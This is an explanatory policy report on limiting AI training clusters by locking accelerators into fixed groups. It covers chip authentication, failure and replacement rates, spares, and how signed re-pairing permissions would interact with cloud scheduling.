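# Authorizing the re-pairing of locked AI chip groups after failures and cloud rescheduling

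## How AI chips can be locked into fixed groups

Accelerators are processors built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centers. Developers of large AI models connect thousands of them into one cluster, and the chips exchange data constantly while they train a model. Some researchers and officials want a way to limit the size of such clusters. One proposal, called the fixed set, would do this by restricting the links between chips. Each accelerator would exchange data at high speed only with a predefined list of other accelerators, and at very low speed, or not at all, with everything else. The chips joined by a fixed set form a locked group, and the cap is the largest number of chips a group may contain.

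The membership of a locked group has to change over time because accelerators fail, cloud companies regroup their machines between jobs, and owners move hardware between sites. Changing which chips belong to a group is called re-pairing, and somebody has to authorize it. The cap would be ineffective if the operator (the company or agency that runs the chips) could re-pair at will, but without any re-pairing, each failed chip would permanently shrink its group. The natural compromise is a re-pairing permission, a digitally signed message that authorizes the chips to accept a new membership list. No such system is in use, so the evidence on how one might work comes from published designs, data on failures and scheduling, and working systems that solve part of the problem.

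### Why the limit sits on the links

In large-scale training, many copies of a model run in parallel, each on a different share of the data. After each step, every copy has a set of gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters, and the copies must average these before the next step can begin. This creates traffic between the copies that grows with the size of the model and recurs every few seconds. During inference, when a finished model runs for its users, each copy receives and produces text without needing data from the other copies.

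Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give rough estimates of the gap between training and inference traffic. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients total about 1.34 terabytes, which each node (a tightly connected unit of accelerators) would have to send and receive at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the average traffic is on the order of 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. A node of 72 GPUs that serves the same model to users, with each GPU handling 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. The estimates are loose, as they acknowledge, but the ratio is about 100,000 to one, so the gap would remain large even if the estimates were far off. On a small test cluster, they measured 2 to 3 GB/s between machines during training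 and about 10 kilobytes per second during text inference.

Today's clusters have two layers of network. NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip link, carries 900 GB/s for each H100 accelerator and 1,800 GB/s for each chip of the later Blackwell generation, counting both directions, according to *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026). *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit of electrical links this fast at one rack, or about 72 to 144 GPUs. Beyond the rack, networks such as InfiniBand connect far more devices at much lower bandwidth per GPU. A cap of a few hundred chips would leave today's fastest groups intact but cut the wider network that joins them into a training cluster. Optical links may change this, since they could support fast groups of more than 1,152 GPUs.

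Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips can slow large training runs while sparing ordinary commercial use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips, which is enough for efficient inference, with links between groups slow enough that a large training run takes about 100 times as long.

### The Commerce Department's request and the RAND paper

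The idea entered US policy through export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips. The bureau also asked the public for technical solutions that might exempt some chips from the restrictions. An exempt chip would have to remain useful for small- and medium-scale training but be hard to combine with many others.

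In the bureau's example, a product might contain up to 256 accelerators, together with ordinary processors and network cards, all joined at high bandwidth. Traffic between the product and anything outside it could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would prove its membership to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in its own tamperproof component.

As worded, the limit applies to the whole set. If 256 accelerators share 1 GB/s, each has about 4 megabytes per second, compared with 450 GB/s in each direction over NVLink for a single H100. At 1 GB/s, the 1.34 terabytes of gradients in the DeepSeek example would take about 22 minutes to leave the group, making a ten-second training step more than 130 times longer. Restricting one direction is enough to slow training this way, because a group that takes part in training must both send and receive. The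 other direction stays free for jobs such as loading a model.

The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent and for comments on timelines, costs and demand, but it did not ask what should happen when one of the 256 accelerators breaks.

In a reply for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, Chaudhry and Klein (2024, *FLI Response to BIS*) suggested an alternative to a permanent list. Hardware could require remote approval whenever it detected that it was part of a cluster with certain properties, such as size or link speed. An authority would then stay involved after the sale.

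In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, published a paper on hardware-enabled governance that gave the fixed set its name. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes their version: an accelerator can communicate at high bandwidth with a selected number of preauthorized chips in its pod (another word for the group), but only at restricted bandwidth outside it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp's team with introducing the mechanism, although the Commerce Department's example already contained the main parts: a bounded group, slower communication across its boundary, and devices that authenticate one another. The idea has since spread to treaty proposals, and the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* still lists selling chips in fixed sets as a possible condition for export.

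### Keys, signatures and attestation

Locking the links requires each chip to reliably identify the chip at the other end of a cable. Anyone can copy a serial number, so the standard tool is a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. Each chip has a private key that never leaves it and a public key that anyone can have. The chip uses its private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has altered the message since.

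In a simple lock based on this, accelerator A stores a membership list with the public keys of the chips in its group. When a cable connects A to B, A sends B a fresh random number. B signs the number and returns the signature, and A checks it against the keys on the list. If one of the keys verifies the signature, the fast link opens; otherwise, the link stays slow or closed. The number has to be fresh so that an attacker can't record one of B's answers and replay it from a different chip.

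Someone could get around a check made only at the moment of connection by moving the far end of the cable afterward. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore consider encrypting all the traffic that leaves an accelerator, so that only chips with the right decryption keys can use it. Whoever distributes those keys controls the size of the group. The H100 already has dedicated circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, and O'Gara and colleagues expect NVLink would need similar circuits. Repeated random challenges are a possible fallback but would probably be less secure.

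A verifier needs to check a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) as well as its identity, because a genuine chip running altered firmware could ignore its membership list. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the software loaded on it, signs the result together with its identity, and sends the signed statement to the verifier, who compares the measurement with the approved version. Parts of this process are in commercial use. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip starts only with signed firmware and can produce attestation reports.

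However, Nvidia built these features for cloud customers, who share machines and have no physical access to the chip. According to Ansari, the RAND team found that the features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers reach a similar judgment about commercial chip security in general. They estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden it sufficiently.

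### Two designs

In a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways of limiting a cluster with these tools. In the first, the fixed set, the manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod and authorizes each one in advance to connect only with the others. A root of trust, the protected component on which the rest of a chip's security depends, guards this arrangement. The chips also check for unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or an additional chip on the pod, and stop working if they find any.

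The second design, the adjustable cap, limits how many chips each accelerator may connect to instead of listing its permitted partners. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and authenticates its partners before exchanging data with them, but it may connect to any authorized chips up to the limit. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the limit. The chips check it periodically, and if that body has lowered it, they restrict or close links until they comply.

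If a chip fails under an adjustable cap, the operator can replace it with another authorized chip without anyone's approval, provided that the failed chip no longer counts toward the limit. Under a fixed set, the spare isn't on any member's list, so every surviving member has to accept a new list before the spare can do any work.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the adjustable cap in one place as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips, and in another as a limit on how many chips each chip may communicate with. The second kind of limit does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. If every accelerator may have eight partners, and different accelerators may have different partners, the operator can link thousands of chips in a chain, passing data from neighbor to neighbor, without any chip exceeding its limit. A common method of averaging gradients uses a similar layout, a ring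 in which each chip exchanges data with only two others. A per-chip limit restricts the size of a cluster only if all the members also have the same partners, which a shared membership list guarantees.

Counting the whole cluster would solve the problem, but this is hard for individual devices because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a network card or switch receives information only about the devices connected directly to it. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but it runs under the operator's control, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it without creating easy ways to cheat.

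### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari considers chip-enforced restrictions on chip-to-chip links speculative, meaning they have no clear route to implementation, and rates limits on cluster size imposed by the surrounding infrastructure as near-term.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter estimate of less than one year of further research for fixed sets, but this applies to modified equipment and network programming. For controls inside the chip, it also gives an estimate of several years of development, which removes most of the disagreement. Re-pairing depends on these less mature on-chip controls, because a signed permission is needed only once the chips enforce the list. Where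 slow cables alone enforce the limit, a technician can replace a dead accelerator and an inspector can check the cabling afterward.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to every link limit, whoever enforces it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups and comparable results, so Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term utility of fixed sets "increasingly questionable." The best-known method of this kind, DiLoCo, lets each group train alone for many steps before the groups average their progress. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it in experiments published in July 2026, using four A100 GPUs (an older Nvidia model) in two machines. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run, because the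 exchanges came in bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s and the alarm threshold was 0.001 GB/s. This suggests that a very strict limit could still work, but that the Commerce Department's example of 1 GB/s may be too loose, since 100 gigabytes can cross that boundary in under two minutes. In the DeepSeek calculation, exchanging every 500 steps likewise reduces the slowdown at 1 GB/s from 130-fold to about 27 percent, if the method works as well at that scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments were small, with models that fitted on one or two GPUs. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its reports, and the tests left out reinforcement learning and methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

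So a link limit would have to be strict, and it might still become less effective as training methods improve. Re-pairing is worth working out only if somebody decides that the remaining benefit justifies the effort.

### The problem of the spare chip

O'Gara and colleagues discuss replacement only briefly. They write that accelerators and network devices in a big cluster break often enough that a workable design must let operators replace them from time to time, but they give no figure. They expect this to be particularly difficult with the fixed set. One of their open research questions is whether there is a secure way to update which chips a pod permits, so that an operator can replace broken hardware. They also ask whether flexible caps or lists would create weaknesses that an attacker with moderate resources, far short of a state's, could exploit.

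Repairs and attacks are hard to tell apart. A fixed set is easiest to trust if nothing can alter its membership list after the chips leave the factory. If the list can be altered, an attacker could forge an update that adds chips to a group without physically tampering with the hardware. The chips in O'Gara and colleagues' fixed set are supposed to stop working when someone connects an additional accelerator to the pod, but a technician who fits a legitimate spare also connects an unfamiliar accelerator. The chips cannot distinguish the two events from the wiring, so they need a message they can verify, signed with a key that the operator does not control. The body that holds this key is the signer, and its workload depends first on how often accelerators fail.

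## How often failed chips would force a group to change

Most interruptions of a large training run do not require a new accelerator. A GPU may hang, lose contact with its host computer or report a memory error, and then work normally after a reset. It keeps its private key, so the rest of its locked group can still authenticate it. The group needs permission to re-pair only when an accelerator with a different key replaces one of its members.

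### Faults that a reset clears

Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for operators, matches error codes to remedies. For example, when an A100 detects a bad row in its memory, it can substitute a spare row built into the chip. The operator restarts the affected program and resets the GPU at a convenient time. The operator considers returning the GPU to the manufacturer only if substitutions fail. Google Cloud's *Report faulty host* likewise points customers to a way to check whether a reset or reboot fixes a fault before they report the machine.

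Error counts are therefore a poor guide to how many chips need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its 848 Nvidia Ampere GPUs logged 63,253 errors, and the usual remedy was a reset or a reboot. About 61 percent were memory errors that the chip had failed to isolate, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of those. Uncorrectable "double-bit" memory errors appeared on only six of the Ampere GPUs, mostly during initial testing, and the staff probably replaced all six. That is about 0.3 percent of GPUs a year, not counting any replaced for other reasons. The length of an outage is also a poor guide, since a reboot fixed an error that had taken a machine out of service for 23 hours.

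ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a much larger record. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents over three months and 778,135 training jobs. GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs together account for less than 0.5 percent of the incidents. The true share caused by faulty GPUs is higher, because the biggest category, errors in Nvidia's CUDA programming software (36 percent), mixes faulty hardware with faulty code. In one month's sample from jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses came from the infrastructure and the other 41 from users' code.

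When ByteDance's system cannot quickly identify a faulty machine, it evicts a whole set of suspect machines and brings in standbys, because a long diagnosis would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In a locked group, a standby from outside the group would need a permission even if the evicted machine later proved healthy, so operators who work this way would request more permissions than they have broken chips.

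### One fault, several new identities

When a GPU does need replacing, the technician often replaces the larger unit that contains it. According to Dell's repair instructions, a replacement A100 board comes with eight new GPUs already attached. Under Lenovo's instructions, *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard*, two people lift out the entire GPU assembly, which the owner can then ship back for replacement.

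In Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems, the usual unit is a tray. A GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, according to Nvidia's *Appendix B*. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) adds that nine more trays hold the switches that connect all 72 GPUs over NVLink. A broken switch can disturb the whole rack, but replacing it doesn't change any accelerator's identity, so a membership list that covers only accelerators doesn't need to change.

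Cloud companies already handle faults at more than one scale. Google Cloud lets customers report a single faulty host, or a whole block of hosts if several hosts or an NVLink switch are at fault. In its requirements for cloud partners, Nvidia (2026) asks for a way to return either one node or a full rack for maintenance, and for NVLink to be reconfigured whenever a node leaves.

One dead GPU can therefore change one, four, eight or 72 entries on a membership list. Swapping an eight-GPU board to replace one dead GPU also removes seven working ones from the group. Those seven may well return to service elsewhere, so the new list has to exclude them as strictly as the dead one. Nvidia requires that replacement parts for its own DGX GB200 systems come from Nvidia, so it could record the identity of each part before shipping it.

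### What recent clusters report

Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, reported in 2024, was for some time the standard reference. According to *Enhancing Cluster Resilience* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the cluster of 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. With eight GPUs to a server, that is nearly four interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

Meta has since published better data in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The paper classifies 678 interruptions, or about 73 days' worth at that rate if each server holds eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused the most, at 155, followed by devices on PCIe (the standard connection inside a server)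 at 122. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, had fallen to 50 after Meta began to isolate malfunctioning GPUs aggressively.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many accelerators need replacing. GPU memory, computation and temperature faults together caused 214 interruptions. If each had required a new GPU, Meta would have replaced about 3.3 percent of its GPUs a year. Including every PCIe fault, some of which involved GPUs, raises this to 5.2 percent. Both figures are probably too high for this job, because resets clear some faults and a bad machine can interrupt a run repeatedly. For example, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. But the counts also omit GPUs that failed between runs or in testing.

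Larger clusters may have more failures per GPU. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, whereas the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would predict a failure about every 50 minutes. If GPU faults caused the same share of failures at the larger scale, there would be about 9 GPU faults a year for every 100 GPUs.

Some published rates are far higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. This figure does not separate accelerators from other hardware, so it is not a chip replacement rate. New equipment also fails more often. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent after its operators dealt with recurring faults. Delta's bad memory also showed up mostly in testing.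 Manufacturers could therefore run a group hard for some weeks before locking its membership list, so that many of the weak chips fail while they are still easy to replace.

Repairs can take a while. On a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 early-life accelerators in 2025, *SIGMA* (2025) found that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on how fast nodes returned, and users reserved backup capacity in the meantime. A chip that comes back repaired with its key intact can rejoin its group under the old list, so the operator has to choose between waiting for it and asking for permission to change the group.

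### A fleet of 1,000 groups

If 5 percent of accelerators need replacing each year, a signer for a fleet of 1,000 locked groups with 64 accelerators each would handle about 3,200 replacements a year, or nearly nine a day. The 5 percent rate is near the top of the range from Meta's 32,000-GPU job and below the estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

If chips fail independently, the probability that all 64 members of a group survive the year is 0.95^64, or just under 4 percent. Without re-pairing, fewer than 40 of the 1,000 groups would still be complete. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates, and its last column covers groups built with eight extra accelerators.

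| Accelerators replaced per year | Replacements in the fleet | Groups of 64 still complete after a year | Groups of 72 with at least 64 working after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 640 (about 2 a day) | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 1,920 (about 5 a day) | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 3,200 (nearly 9 a day) | 4% | 99% |
| 10% | 6,400 (nearly 18 a day) | 0.1% | 71% |

A small office could handle nine permissions a day, and even the load in the 10 percent case. The number of chip identities involved is more of a concern. If each failure leads to the swap of an eight-GPU board, the signer still handles about nine requests a day, but the swaps bring in about 70 new accelerators and release about 61 working ones each day. Over a year, the new accelerators would equal 40 percent of the fleet.

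The table assumes that chips fail independently, which is a simplification. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for cluster reliability, cites findings that systematic failures are orders of magnitude more common than random ones. A defective batch of chips or a bad cooling loop would concentrate failures in a few groups. For the same total number of failures, more groups would then remain complete than the table suggests, but the affected groups would lose many chips at once.

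### Running short or replacing the whole group

An operator could avoid needing permission to re-pair chips by letting groups shrink as chips fail. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, the average group loses about three of its 64 accelerators in the first year and about 12 over four years. The effect on jobs depends on the software. Most large-scale training requires every participating GPU to be working, so a job written for 64 accelerators cannot start on 63 without reconfiguration. If the operator plans jobs for 60 accelerators instead, about 78 percent of groups can still run them after a year.

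Meta's newer method divides a job into copies of the model, called replicas. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. But each replica has thousands of GPUs, so one failure can idle many others until Meta finds a substitute. Meta keeps GPUs on standby because having its cloud reallocate the whole job can take up to five minutes. If the GPUs were locked into a fixed set, Meta would also have to wait for permission to use the substitute.

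Replacing the whole group at the first failure would be very expensive. The operator would remove 63 working accelerators for every broken one, and would replace about 205,000 a year to keep 64,000 running. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that a 72-GPU GB200 rack costs about $3.9 million including networking and storage, or roughly $54,000 per GPU.

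The manufacturer could reduce the loss by taking the group back, replacing the dead chip, locking the group again and returning it. But this is re-pairing done in a factory, so it needs the same authority over the membership list, and it also requires shipping a rack.

### Building in spares

Spares are the most plausible way to do without frequent permissions. The manufacturer puts more accelerators on the original list than the operator needs, and the extra ones take over as others fail. Suppose that the operator needs 64, the group has s spares, and each accelerator fails within the year with probability p. The group still has 64 working accelerators if at most s of its 64 + s members fail. The binomial formula gives the probability:

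P = Σ (from k = 0 to s) C(64 + s, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(64 + s − k)

k is the number of failures, and C(64 + s, k) is the number of ways to choose which k accelerators fail. With p = 0.05 and four spares, P is about 75 percent. With eight spares, in a group of 72, it is about 99 percent, so around ten of the 1,000 groups have more failures than spares in the first year.

A group of 72 also happens to match one NVL72 rack with two trays held in reserve. But if technicians permanently remove a whole tray whenever one of its four GPUs fails, losing two trays uses up all the spares. The share of groups with 64 working accelerators after a year then falls from 99 percent to about 32 percent. Spares work well only if the operator can leave a damaged tray in place and keep using its three good GPUs.

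The spares also run out if nobody replaces failed chips. A group of 72 drops below 64 working chips after about two and a half years on average, and after four years only about 6 percent of groups still have at least 64. To keep 99 percent of groups at full strength for four years, the manufacturer would have to install 25 spares in each, making groups of 89.

For the one-year version, 1,000 groups need 8,000 spares, which adds 12.5 percent to the 64,000 accelerators in use. At Patel and Nishball's prices, the spares account for about $430 million of the fleet's $3.9 billion total cost. The proportion is not unusual. Prabhudev and Ketkar write in the Google Cloud article *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* that companies can end up buying 10 to 20 percent more hardware than they need as a buffer, and Cui and colleagues project 5 to 20 percent from Delta's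 record.

In an ordinary buffer, however, any spare can replace any broken accelerator in the fleet, so about 3,500 spares would be enough to keep all 64,000 places filled for a year with 99 percent probability. The lock more than doubles the number needed, because a spare in one group cannot replace an accelerator in another.

A regulator could also object to spares, because each one is a working accelerator on a fast link and an operator has little reason to leave it idle. If the cap is 64 chips, a group of 72 starts 12.5 percent above it and a group of 89 starts 39 percent above it. Firmware could keep the spares switched off until other members fail, but the chips would then need proof that a silent member has failed and is not just disconnected.

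Counting the spares toward the cap is simpler. A group would then have 64 accelerators in all, and the operator would plan its jobs for 56. About 99.6 percent of groups would still have at least 56 working after a year. The operator may use all 64 while they still work. Spares counted this way don't weaken the cap, but the operator can depend on fewer accelerators. They would also make re-pairing permissions less urgent, since a group with spares left can wait for its replacement chip.

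### Putting the limit at the group's boundary

Another approach avoids the membership list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes using network equipment at the edge of the group to limit traffic. A physical switch on the equipment would allow either a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, or a very low one, such as 1 megabit per second.

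The limit is set low to allow for progress in distributed training, which they assume could cut the traffic between groups 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still achieve their intended 100-fold slowdown. Loading Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, into a group at that speed would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow periodic fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours.

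This kind of equipment restricts traffic regardless of which accelerators produce it, so the operator can replace a dead GPU without a signature, and one pool of spares can again serve every group. The method also works with chips already in use.

The repair itself then becomes the difficult part. Somebody has to make sure that the technician doesn't increase the number of accelerators or leave a hidden link that bypasses the slow equipment. Scher and Thiergart rely on security cameras, random inspections and monitoring of the supply chain for network parts. They also suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because even a wireless link of 500 megabits per second might be enough for distributed training.

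Inspectors guarding a physical boundary would have to watch more repairs than a signer would have to authorize. Replacing a storage drive or a cable does not affect a lock based on chip identities, but any visit to the rack gives a technician a chance to add a connection across a physical boundary. At Meta's rate for the 32,000-GPU job, a fleet of 64,000 GPUs would have about 14 hardware interruptions a day. Some would need only a reset, but many would require a technician to visit the rack, and inspectors would also have to watch routine maintenance.

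Boundary limits therefore suit a treaty that lets inspectors enter the data centers, but they work poorly for exported chips because the seller's government may have no access to the building after delivery. The practical options for exported chips are a lock in the chips with re-pairing permissions, or a lock with enough spares that permissions are rarely needed.

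## Cloud scheduling and moves between sites

Failures would produce a small, steady number of requests to the signer. Cloud scheduling could produce far more, because a cloud company rents the same accelerators to one customer after another and wants to combine them differently for each job. Owners also move, sell and merge machines. Most of these changes would not need a re-pairing permission. The exceptions all combine chips from different groups.

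### How clouds divide fast links today

In Nvidia's rack-scale systems, the GPUs that NVLink can connect to one another form an NVLink domain. According to Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning*, a domain is either one rack of 72 GPUs or two racks of 36 cabled together. An operator can divide a domain into partitions, each for one customer or workload. Nvidia's switch manual states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them. Nvidia's *Manage Partitions* limits each GPU to one partition and requires all the GPUs in a partition to be in the same domain. Nvidia gives examples with 72, 68 and 64 GPUs, the sizes of a full rack and of a rack with one or two four-GPU trays left out.

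Software can divide the hardware further for each job. Many clouds use Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes work across machines. Kubernetes' *DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs Overview* describes ComputeDomains, temporary groups of GPUs in different machines that share memory at full NVLink speed. Nvidia says an access-control system can block access to a GPU's memory even from other GPUs in the same partition. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, uses this software on its 72-GPU racks.

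Each ComputeDomain is set up for one workload, so the number of jobs roughly indicates how often a large operator regroups its chips. ByteDance recorded 778,135 training jobs in three months, or about 8,500 a day. Each domain takes some time to form because helper programs on all the machines have to find one another before the job can start.

Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, can form much larger fast groups. In the TPU v4 system, which Google's engineers described in 2023, optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips by redirecting light with tiny mirrors. The switches change connections in milliseconds and can join blocks from anywhere in a machine of 4,096 chips.

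None of these arrangements limits the operator, who controls the software that makes them. Nvidia's partition controller runs on a switch in the operator's rack and accepts commands to create or delete partitions and to add or remove GPUs. A newer version of Nvidia's documentation describes cloud customers managing partitions themselves once the operator has set up the site. A lock would have to work in the chips, beneath this software, and refuse any connection the membership list does not allow.

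Nvidia's *Networking NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation* describes two ways to define a partition, by the identities of its GPUs or by their physical positions, such as chassis and slot. The operator chooses one when creating the partition and cannot change it later. If a technician replaces a dead GPU, a list of identities needs an update but a list of positions does not. A locked group defined by 64 slots would therefore avoid most re-pairing. But a chip has no secure way to check which slot it is in. It relies on the surrounding equipment for that information, and an operator could set up a second rack that reports the same slot numbers. Identities are harder to fake because they depend on private keys.

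### Dividing a group and joining two

An operator can divide a locked group between jobs without anyone's permission. If a group of 64 chips runs one job on 40 and another on 24, every chip still communicates only with chips on its membership list. The list never changes, so all 64 can work together again when the jobs end. If the software that separates the jobs fails, customers may lose their privacy, but the largest possible cluster is still 64 chips.

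Joining chips from two groups is different because each chip has to accept partners that are not on its list. Combining ten idle accelerators from one group with ten from another would create a cluster of only 20 chips, far below a cap of 64, but each chip would have ten unlisted partners. A rule that allowed unlisted partners in small clusters would require a reliable count of the whole cluster, which individual chips cannot easily make.

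A job needs no permission when every accelerator it uses is on a single group's membership list, or J ⊆ L, where J is the set of accelerators the job uses and L is the list. If no single group's list contains all of J, somebody has to sign a new list before the job can run at full speed.

Nvidia's current hardware labels have the same two-level structure. Every GPU in a 72-GPU rack reports the same domain identifier, and Nvidia explains that dividing the rack into partitions does not change it. Each partition also has its own identifier. In a locked system, the signer would control the equivalent of the domain identifier, and the operator could freely change the equivalent of the partition identifier.

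Where the lock is placed therefore determines how much work the signer has. If each 64-chip block in Google's TPU v4 system were a locked group, every job on more than 64 chips would need a permission. If all 4,096 chips formed one locked group, Google could rearrange the blocks as often as it liked, but the cap would be 4,096 chips.

### Wasted capacity with jobs of 48 and 96 chips

A cloud with 1,000 locked groups of 64 accelerators can run one 48-chip job in each group. That leaves 16 accelerators idle per group, or 16,000 in total, a quarter of the fleet. At Patel and Nishball's price of roughly $54,000 per GPU, the idle accelerators would have cost about $860 million.

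Regrouping would recover nearly all of the unused capacity. The 16 accelerators left over in each of three groups add up to the 48 needed for another job, so every three groups could run four jobs, and the fleet could run 1,333 jobs at once instead of 1,000. No cluster would exceed the cap, but every fourth job would need a permission.

The waste is smaller if the cloud also has customers with small jobs. A 16-chip job fits into the space that a 48-chip job leaves, and it needs no permission. Schedulers already try to fill such gaps, so the lock wastes 25 percent in a cloud whose customers all want 48 chips. The waste can also be larger, because jobs end at different times and leave free chips scattered across groups. If ten groups each have 10 idle chips, 100 chips are free, but no group can start a 48-chip job.

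A 96-chip job cannot fit in a group of 64. If the cap is also 64, the lock is working as intended, and regrouping should not help. If the cap is 128 and the manufacturer happened to build groups of 64, the signer could let the operator form a group of 96 from one and a half existing groups. Three of the original groups could then run two such jobs with no chips left over.

Today, a job that is too big for one rack uses the slower network between racks. According to Nvidia, the widely used scheduler Slurm keeps each job within one NVLink partition by default, but larger jobs can extend over several. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* assumes 50 GB/s per GPU between racks for Nvidia's B200, one-eighteenth of the NVLink speed in each direction. That is still fast enough for a lot of training. In the Commerce Department's example, 64 accelerators would share 1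 GB/s, or about 16 MB/s each, which is 1/3,200 of the assumed speed between racks. The operator could no longer handle large jobs by spreading them across racks, as clouds now routinely do.

### Larger groups

The simplest way to reduce the waste is to build groups whose size suits the jobs. The table shows the share of accelerators that would be idle if every job in the fleet were the same size and nobody could regroup.

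| Accelerators per group | Idle with 48-chip jobs | Idle with 64-chip jobs | Idle with 96-chip jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25% | 0% | Job does not fit |
| 96 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 128 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 192 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 6% | 0% | 25% |

Doubling the group size from 64 to 128 chips makes 96-chip jobs possible but does not help 48-chip jobs. Groups of 192 work for all three job sizes because 192 is a multiple of each. However, they weaken the cap, since an operator could use all 192 chips, three times as many as before, for one training run without permission.

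Customers may also want large groups for inference. *Scaling Inference Prefill* cites production data in which nearly half of AI coding agents' requests exceed 128,000 tokens. Its simulations use up to 288 GPUs for prompts of that length and up to 1,152 for prompts of a million tokens, and they show large gains from keeping all of those GPUs on fast links. Capping groups at 64 or 128 chips could therefore slow some commercial inference. A cap of 1,152 would avoid this but would also give the operator a sizable training cluster.

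An authority that cares mainly about stopping clusters of many thousands of chips could allow larger groups, with a cap of a few hundred chips. This could let it avoid most scheduling requests and reserve permissions for repairs.

### Counting partners instead of naming them

Under an adjustable cap, the operator could combine the leftover chips from three groups at any time without anyone's signature, as long as it stayed within the cap. The 48-chip jobs would then waste almost no chips. For a 96-chip job, the authority could raise the operator's cap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the cap could vary with the activities each owner is authorized to carry out.

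The authority would no longer know which chips work together. It would also need a way to stop operators from linking chips in long chains in which no chip has too many partners.

Even a reliable limit on the size of the whole cluster has a weakness if chips can change partners quickly. Suppose two groups of 64 chips train one model with DiLoCo and need to exchange data only occasionally. The 1.34 terabytes of changes to a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would fit in the memory of eight B200 GPUs, which have 192 gigabytes each. Those eight could leave the first group, join the second and, once the links were open, transfer the data in about a fifth of a second. Eight others would carry data the other way at the same time. All 128 chips could therefore train one model without either cluster ever exceeding 64.

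Requiring chips to keep their partners for a minimum time would make this harder. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo test, the machines exchanged data every 500 steps, which is about 83 minutes at ten seconds a step. A one-hour minimum would therefore be too short to stop such an exchange. A one-day minimum would mean 8,640 steps between exchanges, which would probably hurt the training far more. But it would remove much of the flexibility that made the adjustable cap attractive, since many cloud jobs last less than a day.

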